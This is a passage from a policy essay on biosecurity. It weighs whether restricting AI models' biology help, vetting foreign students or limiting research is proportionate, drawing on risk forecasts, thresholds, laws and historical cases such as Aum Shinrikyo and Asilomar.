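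The weakest input to the estimate is how often people would try to start an epidemic. Righetti cites a count of biological terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2019 that found nine deaths, far too few to estimate that rate. The five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, which Kaelber (2026) mentions in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, can't provide it either, because the users' intentions remain unclear. Security services may have better data, but they do not publish it.

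Righetti's 90% interval for the annual chance of an epidemic runs from 0.02% to 1.4% at baseline and from 0.15% to about 13% with AI help, so the ranges overlap considerably. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) reviewed his model and gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% at baseline and 0.6% with AI help. They had already read his draft, which may have pulled their answers towards his. Among the six experts alone, median expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year.

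Even so, this is close to the assessment Peppin and colleagues asked for, one that covers the whole chain instead of the model alone. A critic who thinks the answer is wrong can now say which of the six numbers to change.

### What forecasters expect

A quicker method is to ask people directly for the final probability. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asking 22 superforecasters and 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

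The researchers then asked how that figure would change if models reached certain abilities. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if a model matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants thought no model would do this until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

The experts' figure of 1.5% is a poor estimate of the present risk, although taken literally it means that the risk is now five times their baseline. A few months after they gave it, with o3's result already public, the institute asked a different group of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists almost the same question. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the new group's median was 0.3%, even though the new wording also counted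 outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion of damage. Perhaps the earlier experts had pictured a model that was as good at coaching laboratory work as it was at the test. People may also react more strongly to a hypothetical breakthrough than to one that has happened without visible consequences.

The second survey measured how the Active Site laboratory trial affected opinions. Sixty-five people answered again after learning the results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

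Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about hypothetical results from future trials. If 25% of beginners with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without, the median forecast of outbreak risk was 0.7%. A fivefold improvement in the laboratory therefore only roughly doubled the forecast risk, as one would expect if beginners are a modest part of the danger and other stages still stop most of them. If half of the participants succeeded, the median was 1.3%. But forecasters predicted that only 7% of the model group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

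*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the gains from research against the danger of biological catastrophe, relies on estimates from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants and calls them probably the best in existence. They may be, but forecasters have since made large errors in both directions. They expected models to take years longer to match top virologists than the models actually took, and they greatly overestimated how well beginners would do in the laboratory. Virologists made the worst predictions about the laboratory trial. Their median forecast was that 40% of the model group would finish, compared with 16% among superforecasters, and only 5.2% did. The groups were small, but expertise in virology didn't guarantee a good forecast of what beginners could do.

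A median also doesn't show how much the forecasters disagreed. In the first round of the second survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. "Human-caused" events included laboratory accidents, which a filter against would-be attackers would do little to prevent.

### A break-even example

The 2025 survey also provides figures for a rough test of whether a restriction prevents more harm than it causes. The researchers asked experts to assume that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, and their median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% when the experts also assumed that developers had to keep frontier models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules), and that major economies required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

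That is a fall of 0.85 percentage points. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, it means 850 fewer expected deaths a year. (Subtracting 0.4% from the better-known 1.5% would give 1,100, but the 1.5% belongs to a different scenario, in which models match virologists on a test.)

A restriction with this benefit would fail the last test of proportionality if it caused more than 850 deaths a year by delaying medicine. Even a short delay could do this. If a new drug would save 10,000 people a year, each month of delay would lead to about 830 deaths, so delaying one such drug by a month every year would roughly cancel out the restriction's benefit. To compare the benefit with losses other than deaths, such as researchers' wasted time, one can use the value of about $8.75 million per life that Righetti took from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. At that value, saving 850 lives a year is worth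 about $7.4 billion a year.

The answer is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | Expected deaths averted per year |
|---|---|
| Risk falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, with 100,000 deaths per epidemic | 850 |
| Same, but limits on models account for only half of the fall | 425 |
| Same as the first row, but the scenario has only a one-in-five chance of being real | 170 |
| Same as the first row, but an epidemic kills 2.5 million | 21,250 |
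| All three changes at once | 2,125 |

The one-half and the one-in-five are only illustrations, but some discounts are necessary. The experts were judging a package that included DNA screening, so model restrictions cannot be credited with the whole benefit. They also assumed that the rules would bind every frontier developer, so a single company's restriction would prevent less. The forecasters in the later survey expected beginners' success rates to stay far below 50%, although their record on the pace of AI progress is a reason for some caution about that forecast.

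A figure of 100,000 deaths understates the average toll, because the survey asked about epidemics with *more than* 100,000 deaths. The 2.5 million in the table is Righetti's central estimate for a lone-wolf epidemic that takes off. With that figure, the restriction saves more than 2,000 lives a year even after both discounts.

Severity is also the easiest assumption to abuse, because a person can justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough catastrophe without changing its probability. The surveys do not estimate how far safeguards would reduce the chance of an epidemic ten times worse than COVID-19, the kind that RAND's August report addressed. Extreme cases can also weigh against restriction, since a rule that delayed a vaccine by a month during a natural pandemic could cause far more than 850 deaths.

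For now, the calculation can help assess particular rules, but it cannot show whether restricting models is justified in general. A narrow block that barely hinders legitimate researchers is justified under nearly all of these assumptions, while one that slows drug development across a whole field is justified only if the probability of misuse is high, the death toll would be very large, or both.

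### Precaution or proof of harm

When estimates differ this much, the decision often depends on who has to prove their case. Under a precautionary approach, a developer restricts a model until the developer can show that it is safe enough. The alternative is to leave the model unrestricted until someone shows that it causes harm.

Waiting for proof works poorly for rare catastrophes, because we would learn very little about the annual risk from a decade without one. If the risk were 1.25% a year, the chance of getting through ten years without such an epidemic would be 88%. If it were 0.3%, the chance would be 97%. Experiments can provide evidence sooner, but they also lag behind new models. At the roundtable convened by the Federation of American Scientists, one participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and tested models created in 2022.

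No trial can show that uplift is exactly zero, so a developer who required proof of safety before lifting a restriction would never lift one. People also die when treatments are delayed, which makes it unclear whether keeping or lifting a restriction is more cautious. The roundtable's summary advised policymakers not to assume that a model's impressive answers translate into real-world ability, or that today's bottlenecks will last.

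A precautionary restriction is easiest to defend when it does little harm itself and is narrow, temporary and easy to reverse. A company can loosen a chatbot filter in an afternoon, but barring someone from a field of study is much harder to reverse and should require stronger evidence.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, a step it described as precautionary and provisional. Its policy required these safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, though it had not concluded that it did. The safeguards included classifiers aimed at weapons-related requests and tighter protection against theft of the model.

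OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology. In the company's framework, a model is "High" if it can meaningfully help novices with some relevant background create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could do so, but applied the safeguards anyway.

Both decisions were reasonable, given how quickly exam scores were rising and how long a laboratory trial would have taken. The companies also had a great deal of discretion, since each had written its own threshold, run or commissioned the tests, decided how much doubt was enough to justify acting, and chosen the response.

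### Thresholds agreed in advance

One way to limit that discretion is to decide beforehand which finding will lead to which action. Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity chief, gives an example from an ordinary disease scare in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026). In 2023 H5N1 bird flu infected a father in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi's team had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found nothing unusual and decided not to alert the president. He argues that such a trigger guards against both missing a real emergency and escalating a false one.

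He proposes three for AI and biology:

- Someone without advanced training uses AI to overcome experimental problems that previously required expert judgement. To find this out, he wants independent evaluators to test models before release.
- An AI-generated sequence of concern reaches a DNA maker or an automated laboratory. This calls for ways to mark and trace the output of biological design tools.
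- There is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. Here he wants wider screening by DNA makers and automated laboratories, and of the benchtop machines that make DNA.

These conditions rightly focus on whether AI is helping people get from an answer on a screen to a result in a laboratory, but they are too vague to settle whether they have been met. The novices studied by Zhang and colleagues outscored experts on virology troubleshooting questions when they had models to help, but they never touched any equipment, so it is unclear whether this meets the first condition. A government would also need to have taken several of the actions already in order to notice that the trigger had occurred.

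Righetti's laboratory threshold is more precise. It requires a randomised trial to show that models raise by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can complete the whole process of making an influenza virus within three months. His planning threshold is an average score of seven out of nine from judges appointed by the American national security community. In RAND's 2023 exercise, teams with only the internet averaged about 3.5 on the same scale. People could object to these thresholds, but they would know whether a result had met them.

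Policy researchers call this an "if-then" approach. The US National Academies recommended it in 2025 as an alternative to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks, according to *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025). RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports strong support for tying concrete triggers to responses set in advance among about 25 experts from government, industry and research who met in Paris the same year.

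RAND has since developed a framework of this kind for biological design tools. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026) matches specific hazardous capabilities to policy responses, including preparations governments can make before a tool reaches the threshold. Lee and colleagues say no mechanism currently exists for linking safeguards to particular advances in these tools. Their framework does not cover general chatbots, but it does cover biological design tools, which company policies for language models leave out.

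The practical weakness of if-then rules is speed, because a threshold that depends on a year-long laboratory trial will always apply to an old model. A workable version would probably need two steps. A high score on a quick test would trigger a limited, provisional safeguard and commit the developer to a slower, better study. The result of that study would then determine whether the safeguard is kept, tightened or allowed to lapse. Anthropic's 2025 decision resembled the first half of this process.

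### What the law requires

No American federal law requires developers to test a language model for biological risk before releasing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a July briefing for Congress, found that Congress had passed no law giving agencies broad powers over AI. The Belfer Center lists what is missing as a result, including outside audits, mandatory incident reports and the authority to stop a deployment.

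Federal controls on biology itself are also patchy. The Congressional Research Service says that the only overarching biosafety and biosecurity rules with enforceable legal penalties belong to the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers a list of dangerous agents and toxins. In May 2025 an executive order told the White House science office to revise or replace the policy on oversight of dual-use research within 120 days and the policy on DNA screening within 90. Fourteen months later, the Congressional Research Service could not establish whether the office had done either. Several bills were before Congress, but Panjabi wrote in October that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening had not moved since January.

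States have gone a little further. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons, and to report serious safety incidents. New York has enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act. Both laws mainly call for openness and leave developers to decide which capabilities should lead to restrictions.

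The federal government has otherwise relied on companies' promises. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. The accord calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". Panjabi objects that the companies also decide for themselves when a risk is serious enough to act on.

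The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to assess and mitigate biological risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and the European Commission also uses it to judge companies that choose another method. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that developers still have considerable discretion over how they evaluate these risks and what they report. Their methods and baselines differ so much that regulators struggle to compare companies' results. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting uplift and a specific response for each capability threshold. Without these, a European regulator can check that a company has assessed the risk but will find it hard to tell whether its restrictions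 are too weak or too strict.

### How a restriction should end

Thresholds usually set when a restriction begins, but they should also set when it ends. A threshold based on capability alone cannot do this, because new models rarely lose abilities that older ones had. OpenAI's 2025 definition of "High" capability makes the problem worse by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021, so help that every free chatbot already gives would still count as a reason for safeguards.

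Better evidence could justify lifting a restriction, but the rule should state in advance how much uplift a study must rule out, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect. The Active Site trial was too imprecise to rule out a gain of just over 10 percentage points on tasks simpler than those in Righetti's threshold. It therefore could not have justified lifting safeguards under a rule like his, even for the models it tested.

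Another reason to review a restriction is a change in how hard the other steps of an attack are. If governments made DNA screening mandatory and it worked well, fewer attackers would get past it, and each chatbot refusal would prevent less harm. A developer or regulator should then recalculate the benefit and relax any restriction whose drawbacks now outweigh it.

Deciding whether to restrict help is harder when it is also available from other sources. A restriction loses most of its value once a rival offers the same help without safeguards, but if every company could drop its safeguards as soon as one competitor did, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them. A government with jurisdiction over all the developers can prevent this by binding them to the same rule. A company acting alone has no power to bind its competitors, and at some point it has to accept that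 its refusals no longer achieve much.

An expiry date would help in all of these cases. The restriction would lapse after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless whoever imposed it published current evidence for keeping it. Renewal could become a formality, and a badly timed lapse could be dangerous, so the review would have to start well before the deadline. But an expiry date would require those imposing the restriction to justify it, as the proportionality test does. Expiry dates are especially important for restrictions on people, which are harder to undo.

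## Limiting who may study and train in biology

Governments rarely stop their own citizens from studying biology. Most limits on training apply either to foreigners or to people who want to handle particular pathogens. These limits differ greatly in how many people they affect.

### Security checks on foreign students

In the United Kingdom, many foreign postgraduates and researchers need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can apply for a visa. The UK government's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* guidance describes the subjects covered as specific and sensitive, but the list is long. For research posts, the University of Cambridge's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) Guidance* (2021) includes zoology, plant sciences and ecology as well as microbiology and genetics. Citizens of the European Economic Area, Australia, Canada, Japan and several other countries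 are exempt, according to Imperial College London's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*.

The scheme is meant to keep knowledge that could help build advanced conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction from people who might misuse it. Seema Malhotra, a Foreign Office minister, defended it in a January 2026 debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Westminster Hall* (2026), arguing that nobody can take back sensitive knowledge after sharing it. She said applications had risen from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 in 2025.

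UK officials rejected about 3% of applications in 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers* (2026). At current volumes, that is roughly 1,000 refusals a year. The rate covers every subject, and the government told Parliament that national security prevents it from releasing figures by country. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the people refused were biologists, or how strong the evidence against them was.

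Most of the refused applicants were probably harmless, because would-be weapon-makers are rare. If 20 of 35,000 applicants planned to take their skills to a weapons programme and vetting caught half of them, a 3% refusal rate would mean that officials turned away 1,050 people to stop ten. The figure of 20 is invented, but any small number gives a similar result. Refusing 1,050 people might still be justified if those ten would have made a real difference to a weapons programme, but it would be much harder to justify if most of the ten then enrolled in another country.

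The scheme also affects the 97% who pass. The Russell Group, an association of leading British research universities, accepted the need for vetting in its *Briefing* (2023) but reported that delays had led doctoral applicants to withdraw and businesses to pull their funding. Its survey of 1,450 students and staff found that student approvals took an average of 53 working days, against an official standard of 30, according to Times Higher Education's *PhD students ‘shunning UK over tardy security checks’* (2023).

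Waiting times seem to have improved since then. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025), 670 of the 33,945 applications made between January and mid-November 2025, or 2%, took longer than 30 working days. But 670 is still a lot of people, and a doctoral project with a fixed start date can collapse over a few weeks' delay. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP whose constituency includes the University of St Andrews, told the January debate about waits of up to six months. A tenth of the university's students who needed clearance had their start dates affected.

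She also described a Syrian academic at St Andrews whose father died while he was renewing his visa. He missed the funeral because leaving the country would have meant restarting both his visa and security applications. When Chamberlain's office rang the Foreign Office helpline, the person who answered did not know that the Foreign Office ran the scheme. The checks finished within the official time limit, so his case is not counted among the 2%.

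Some of these burdens come from poor administration, and a government could remove them without weakening the vetting. More staff, a way to expedite urgent cases and a shorter list of subjects would all help. While these options are available, the scheme has difficulty meeting the requirement to use the least burdensome measure that works.

### Iran and bans by nationality

The United Nations has also tried to limit teaching. In Resolution 1737, reproduced in the UN's *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006), the Security Council called on all states to prevent "specialized teaching or training of Iranian nationals" in disciplines that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear activities or to delivery systems for nuclear weapons. Biology was not among them. The resolution later lapsed, but its provisions came back into force on 27 September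 2025, as AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025) reported.

A worldwide rule has one clear advantage over a national one because a refused student can't simply apply in another country. But institutions can easily apply a narrow clause too broadly, as happened in the Netherlands. Argos' *How to keep out foreign researchers?* reports that the technical universities of Twente and Eindhoven decided to exclude all Iranian students before the government had published its rules. When the rules appeared in 2008, they barred Iranians from sites such as the Petten nuclear reactor and required clearance from the intelligence services for sensitive courses.

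A student, a doctoral researcher and a professor, all living in the Netherlands with both Dutch and Iranian nationality, challenged the rules. In December 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in their favour, finding that the rules conflicted with the ban on discrimination in the European Convention on Human Rights (Univers, 2012). The state had argued that it could not comply with the UN sanctions without treating Iranians differently. The court found this unconvincing because other countries had complied without doing so (Dutch News, *Ban on Iranian students is discriminatory, says supreme court*, 2012).

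European judges have been more willing to accept refusals of individual applicants. DW's *EU court* describes the case of Sahar Fahimian, an Iranian computer scientist with a scholarship for doctoral work on computer security in Germany. The German embassy refused her a visa on security grounds. She held a degree from Sharif University of Technology, which the EU had sanctioned for supporting the Iranian government, particularly in military matters. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany could refuse her.

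A decision based on her subject and former university is narrower than a ban on everyone of her nationality, but the difference could become small in practice. Sharif is one of Iran's leading technical universities, so refusing all its graduates would shut out many of the country's best scientists, whatever their views or plans.

### Checks at the laboratory

American controls focus more on what people will handle than on what they will learn. Anyone who wants access to listed pathogens and toxins, including US citizens, must pass an FBI records check. The Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the system, had 8,902 people on its approved list at the end of 2024. It granted 4,210 approvals that year and barred 18 people, about one for every 230 approvals. The most common reason, in seven of the 18 cases, was that the person was in the country unlawfully.

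The refusal rate may be low because employers have already rejected unsuitable people and people with something to hide don't apply. It may also be low because a search of records is a weak test, since it can't detect the intentions of someone with no convictions. In either case, the burden is light compared with ATAS, because the check covers a few thousand people whose work gives them access to dangerous material and leaves everyone else free to study.

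Under American export rules, giving controlled technical information to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country and may need a licence. The rules exempt ordinary university courses and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists intend to publish and share widely. A foreign doctoral student can therefore usually join a virology laboratory without an export licence, while a company might need one to share a secret production process with the same person. The exemption, which depends on openness rather than danger, protects universities well but leaves most hands-on training outside the rules.

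It is harder to decide whether to restrict amateur biologists. Germany allows genetic engineering only in approved facilities, which rules out most such experiments at home. The United States has no general licence for home or community laboratories, though its rules on listed pathogens apply to everyone. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* groups hobbyists with under-resourced laboratories and inexperienced newcomers as "gray zone" actors, whose intentions are benign or unclear but who may work outside standard safety procedures. It predicts that AI will increase their number. Any harm most of them cause would probably be accidental, and a ban on home laboratories could lead hobbyists to continue in secret.

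### What limits would have changed in past cases

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult whose anthrax programme failed, had the kind of trained members that vetting is supposed to catch. A virologist led its biological work, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Both were Japanese citizens who had taken ordinary courses in Japan, so vetting only foreign students would have missed them. Vetting every student would have required predicting which virology student would join an apocalyptic cult.

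Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* points out that the cult's lead researcher also had the wrong kind of training, since he knew viruses but lacked practical experience with bacteria. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary whose team interviewed imprisoned cult members, likewise said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that such work needs a "hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab".

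Ordinary policing came closer to stopping Aum Shinrikyo than any limit on education could have. In 1990 police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, but resumed the work two years later. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling near one of its buildings. Police took samples but did not test them until after the 1995 subway attack.

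The anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent decades working on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, no plausible limit on studying biology would have excluded the attacker, because he was an American whose own government employed him for his expertise in defending against anthrax.

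A better check on Ivins's access might have stopped him. In 2011 a court-authorised panel of behavioural experts concluded that he had a long history of mental illness that should have disqualified him from a security clearance. The records existed, but nobody with the power to act on them had looked at them. The case supports careful and repeated screening of the few people who handle the most dangerous material. It also shows the limits of relying on credentials, since his were excellent.

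Iraq is the best historical case for vetting students. Rihab Taha, who became a leader of its biological weapons programme, completed a doctorate on plant toxins at the University of East Anglia in 1984. Britain's student vetting scheme, ATAS, did not exist then, but the current version covers plant sciences and would probably have applied to her.

Vetting might not have stopped her. She began her doctorate several years before Iraq revived its biological weapons work in the mid-1980s, so a vetting officer might have found nothing against her except her nationality and her employer. Refusing her on those grounds would have meant refusing most Iraqi government scientists, and Iraq could have sent her to another country. A refusal could have delayed the programme or left it with a weaker leader, but only a broad exclusion agreed among many countries would have provided that benefit reliably.

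### Whether skill is the main barrier

These cases leave open how much the training itself mattered. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, believes that skill and organisation are the main obstacles to a biological weapon, and that analysts give far too much weight to written information. Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security, has made a similar case in her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*

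Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* takes its main example from the Soviet Union. Scientists at a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff were professionals with state support, but they could not produce the weapon until some of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site then took another three years, and the whole effort took five.

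She argues that tacit knowledge exists in individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals have skills, some of which they use without noticing. Teams have shared knowledge that no single member fully has, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations have habits that help or hinder learning, and secrecy usually hinders it. An attacker would need all of this at every stage, from choosing an agent to releasing it.

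In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera describes the same problem for individual biologists, who learn by apprenticeship, more like surgeons or plumbers than mathematicians, and improve by failing repeatedly under someone who can tell them why. One reader who had worked with DNA replied that this was exaggerated, since first-year university courses teach many of the techniques involved. The reader also thought Aum too incompetent to generalise from and pointed to the Rajneeshees, a religious group that contaminated salad bars in Oregon in 1984. That attack made 751 people ill but killed nobody.

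In October 2026 Jia and colleagues at SecureBio made a more systematic reply. They object to treating tacit knowledge as one barrier, because some kinds of it are easy to acquire. Their estimates run as follows:

| Skill | Time to acquire it |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in the right order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
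| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They also point out that many people already have the basic skills. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students a year compete in iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, so the shortage of expert judgement gives less protection than people assume.

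The argument depends mostly on that last claim, and the degree count does not establish it. Many of those graduates are ecologists or physiologists who have never grown a virus, and most of Active Site's beginners failed at simplified tasks in eight weeks, even if bad advice explains part of that. The SecureBio scientists based their time estimates on their own laboratory experience. The estimates are plausible for separate skills, but an attacker would have to combine the skills without a supervisor.

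The Soviet evidence also has a weakness. At Stepnogorsk, an industrial plant, the Soviets were trying to make an anthrax weapon in bulk, and anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. Someone hoping to start an epidemic might not need to work on that scale. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case is therefore strongest for large weapons programmes. It is less certain for the lone attackers whom many AI researchers fear most, and much of the disagreement comes from people picturing different attacks.

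The dispute matters for policy because whatever strengthens the case for limiting training weakens the case for limiting models, and vice versa. If skill is the main barrier, an attacker would gain more from years of practice beside an experienced virologist than from anything a chatbot can write. Limiting that practice would then help prevent misuse, and a chatbot's refusals would prevent less. If the necessary skills take weeks to learn and hundreds of thousands of people already have them, training limits come far too late. Information and advice would then make up more of what an attacker lacks, which strengthens the case for restricting models.

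It is inconsistent to argue both that foreign students must stay out of laboratories because hands-on skill is decisive and that chatbots are dangerous because hands-on skill hardly matters. A person could reasonably support some limits on both training and models by holding that basic skills are common and expert judgement is rare. On that view, limits would make sense for a small amount of advanced training and for models good enough to replace an expert's judgement, but not for a whole biology degree or for textbook answers.

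Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants policy to disrupt the acquisition of expertise, but her proposals don't target students. She favours export controls on equipment, which force a covert programme to combine parts from many suppliers, and on-site inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. Her account also implies that a student returning from abroad brings back only part of what a programme needs, because the rest is knowledge shared among the members of the foreign team.

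Automation could make limits on training less useful. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise easier to transfer. Rules on who may use automated laboratories would then give more protection than rules on who may learn to do the work by hand.

### The cost of fewer biologists

Any limit broad enough to noticeably reduce the number of potential attackers would also reduce the number of people who diagnose infections, investigate outbreaks and develop vaccines. In Righetti's baseline for lone attackers, 150,000 biologists with doctorates account for about 1,500 expected deaths a year. As a rough comparison, cutting their number by a tenth at random would avert about 150 expected deaths a year and leave the world with 15,000 fewer biologists.

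That is one death averted for every hundred years of a biologist's work. If the average biologist saves more than one life per century of work, the cut does more harm than good. The loss would be somewhat smaller than this suggests, since the people excluded would do other useful work, and Righetti's figures could understate the risk. But even if the risk were ten times as high, the break-even point would be only one life saved per decade of work.

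Vetting is supposed to identify dangerous people better than a random cut would. Its value depends almost entirely on how well it does this, and the published figures for ATAS are not enough to check. Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous, and would have missed Aum's scientists and Ivins. It also places suspicion on people such as the Syrian academic at St Andrews, who accepted the need for checks and asked only for a way to speed them up.

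Losing talent to other countries can also weaken security directly. Chamberlain told Parliament that some researchers had given up on British posts and gone to other countries with strong research. Britain lost the work of those who were harmless, and any who were dangerous are now learning the same skills where British officials cannot watch them. A country acting alone can protect its own secrets by limiting who trains there, but it has much less power to keep anyone from learning general biological skills.

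### Teaching responsibility

A milder approach is to train everyone and cover safety and misuse in the training. Many scientists get little training in either. The Public Health Agency of Canada says in its biosecurity course that formal biosecurity training is often lacking and that laboratory meetings often ignore the topic, even among researchers who handle regulated material. It suggests small steps such as raising dual-use risks at the next meeting and reviewing the laboratory's procedures with misuse in mind.

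Scientists have also written codes of conduct. Chinese and American universities worked with an international network of science academies to develop the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, under which researchers and institutions should consider misuse at every stage of their work. Amateur biologists in Europe and North America drafted their own codes in 2011, committing themselves to safety and peaceful purposes. These codes are voluntary, and a dishonest person could sign one and ignore it.

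There is almost no evidence that such teaching prevents deliberate misuse. Attacks are too rare to compare their rates among trained and untrained scientists, and a lecture on ethics would probably not have changed the mind of Aum's leader. Course evaluations usually measure whether participants know more afterwards, which is a poor substitute for measuring whether they act differently. A scientist may understand the risks and still ignore them if nobody else in the laboratory takes them seriously or if raising a concern would delay a publication.

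The case for training is stronger when the aim is to prevent accidents and notice trouble early. The Federal Select Agent Program reports no deaths among laboratory workers, and no illness among the public, from work with listed agents in regulated laboratories since the program began in 2003. That record can't be attributed to training alone, because the system also includes inspections and secure facilities. GovAI argues that safety training and reporting near misses also make unauthorised work more visible. In a case like that of Ivins, a colleague who knew what normal work looks like, and whom to tell when something seemed wrong, might have helped.

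Some programmes attach conditions to their teaching. iGEM, for example, requires its student teams to describe their projects' risks so that specialists can review them. The FBI has for years built relationships with community laboratories instead of trying to close them, so amateurs have somebody to call if a newcomer worries them. GovAI proposes going further by making biosafety certification a condition of access to AI models with high-risk biological capabilities.

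An attacker could pass a safety course, so requiring a certificate would mainly screen out careless people. It would be a far lighter burden than exclusion if people outside universities could earn one. If only large institutions could issue certificates, the hobbyists and small laboratories that most need the training would be shut out.

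## What past limits on research and publication achieved

Governments, funders and scientists have limited particular experiments or the publication of results more often than the training of biologists. They have done so for about fifty years, long enough to see what some of the limits achieved.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg's group at Stanford University was working with DNA from a monkey tumour virus and a gut bacterium, and nobody knew whether bacteria carrying such genes could escape and make people ill. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with this "recombinant" DNA. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the debate, describes the halt as voluntary and provisional. The plan was to wait for an international conference on the risks.

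The conference met at Asilomar, in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the participants agreed that researchers should plan containment as part of an experiment, and that its strength should match the estimated risk. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* explains that the participants knew their first estimates would be partly guesswork and expected to revise them as they learned more. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines in 1976 and began loosening them within a few years because the feared hazards had not appeared.

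Asilomar probably prevented few accidents, if any. Its clearest benefit was political. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's explanation that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Congress debated several bills in the late 1970s and passed none. The researchers' self-restraint may have helped prevent legislation, though universities and scientific societies also lobbied hard.

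Some scientists had objected from the start that safety precautions would hold back research. At an earlier Asilomar meeting, Francis Black of Yale warned that they would reduce the number of grants and slow down cancer research. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes him as saying "It behooves us to accept some risk", even if five or ten people died.

The guidelines put a Harvard team at a disadvantage in the race to make human insulin in bacteria, which Stephen Hall describes in his history *Invisible Frontiers* (1987). In 1978 the team had to take its work to a high-security British laboratory at Porton Down, because it lacked the containment that the American rules required. Its competitors at the company Genentech built the gene chemically, which the guidelines did not cover, and won. Patients still got their insulin, so the loss was mostly Harvard's. But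 the rules had treated two routes to the same harmless product differently because of where the DNA came from.

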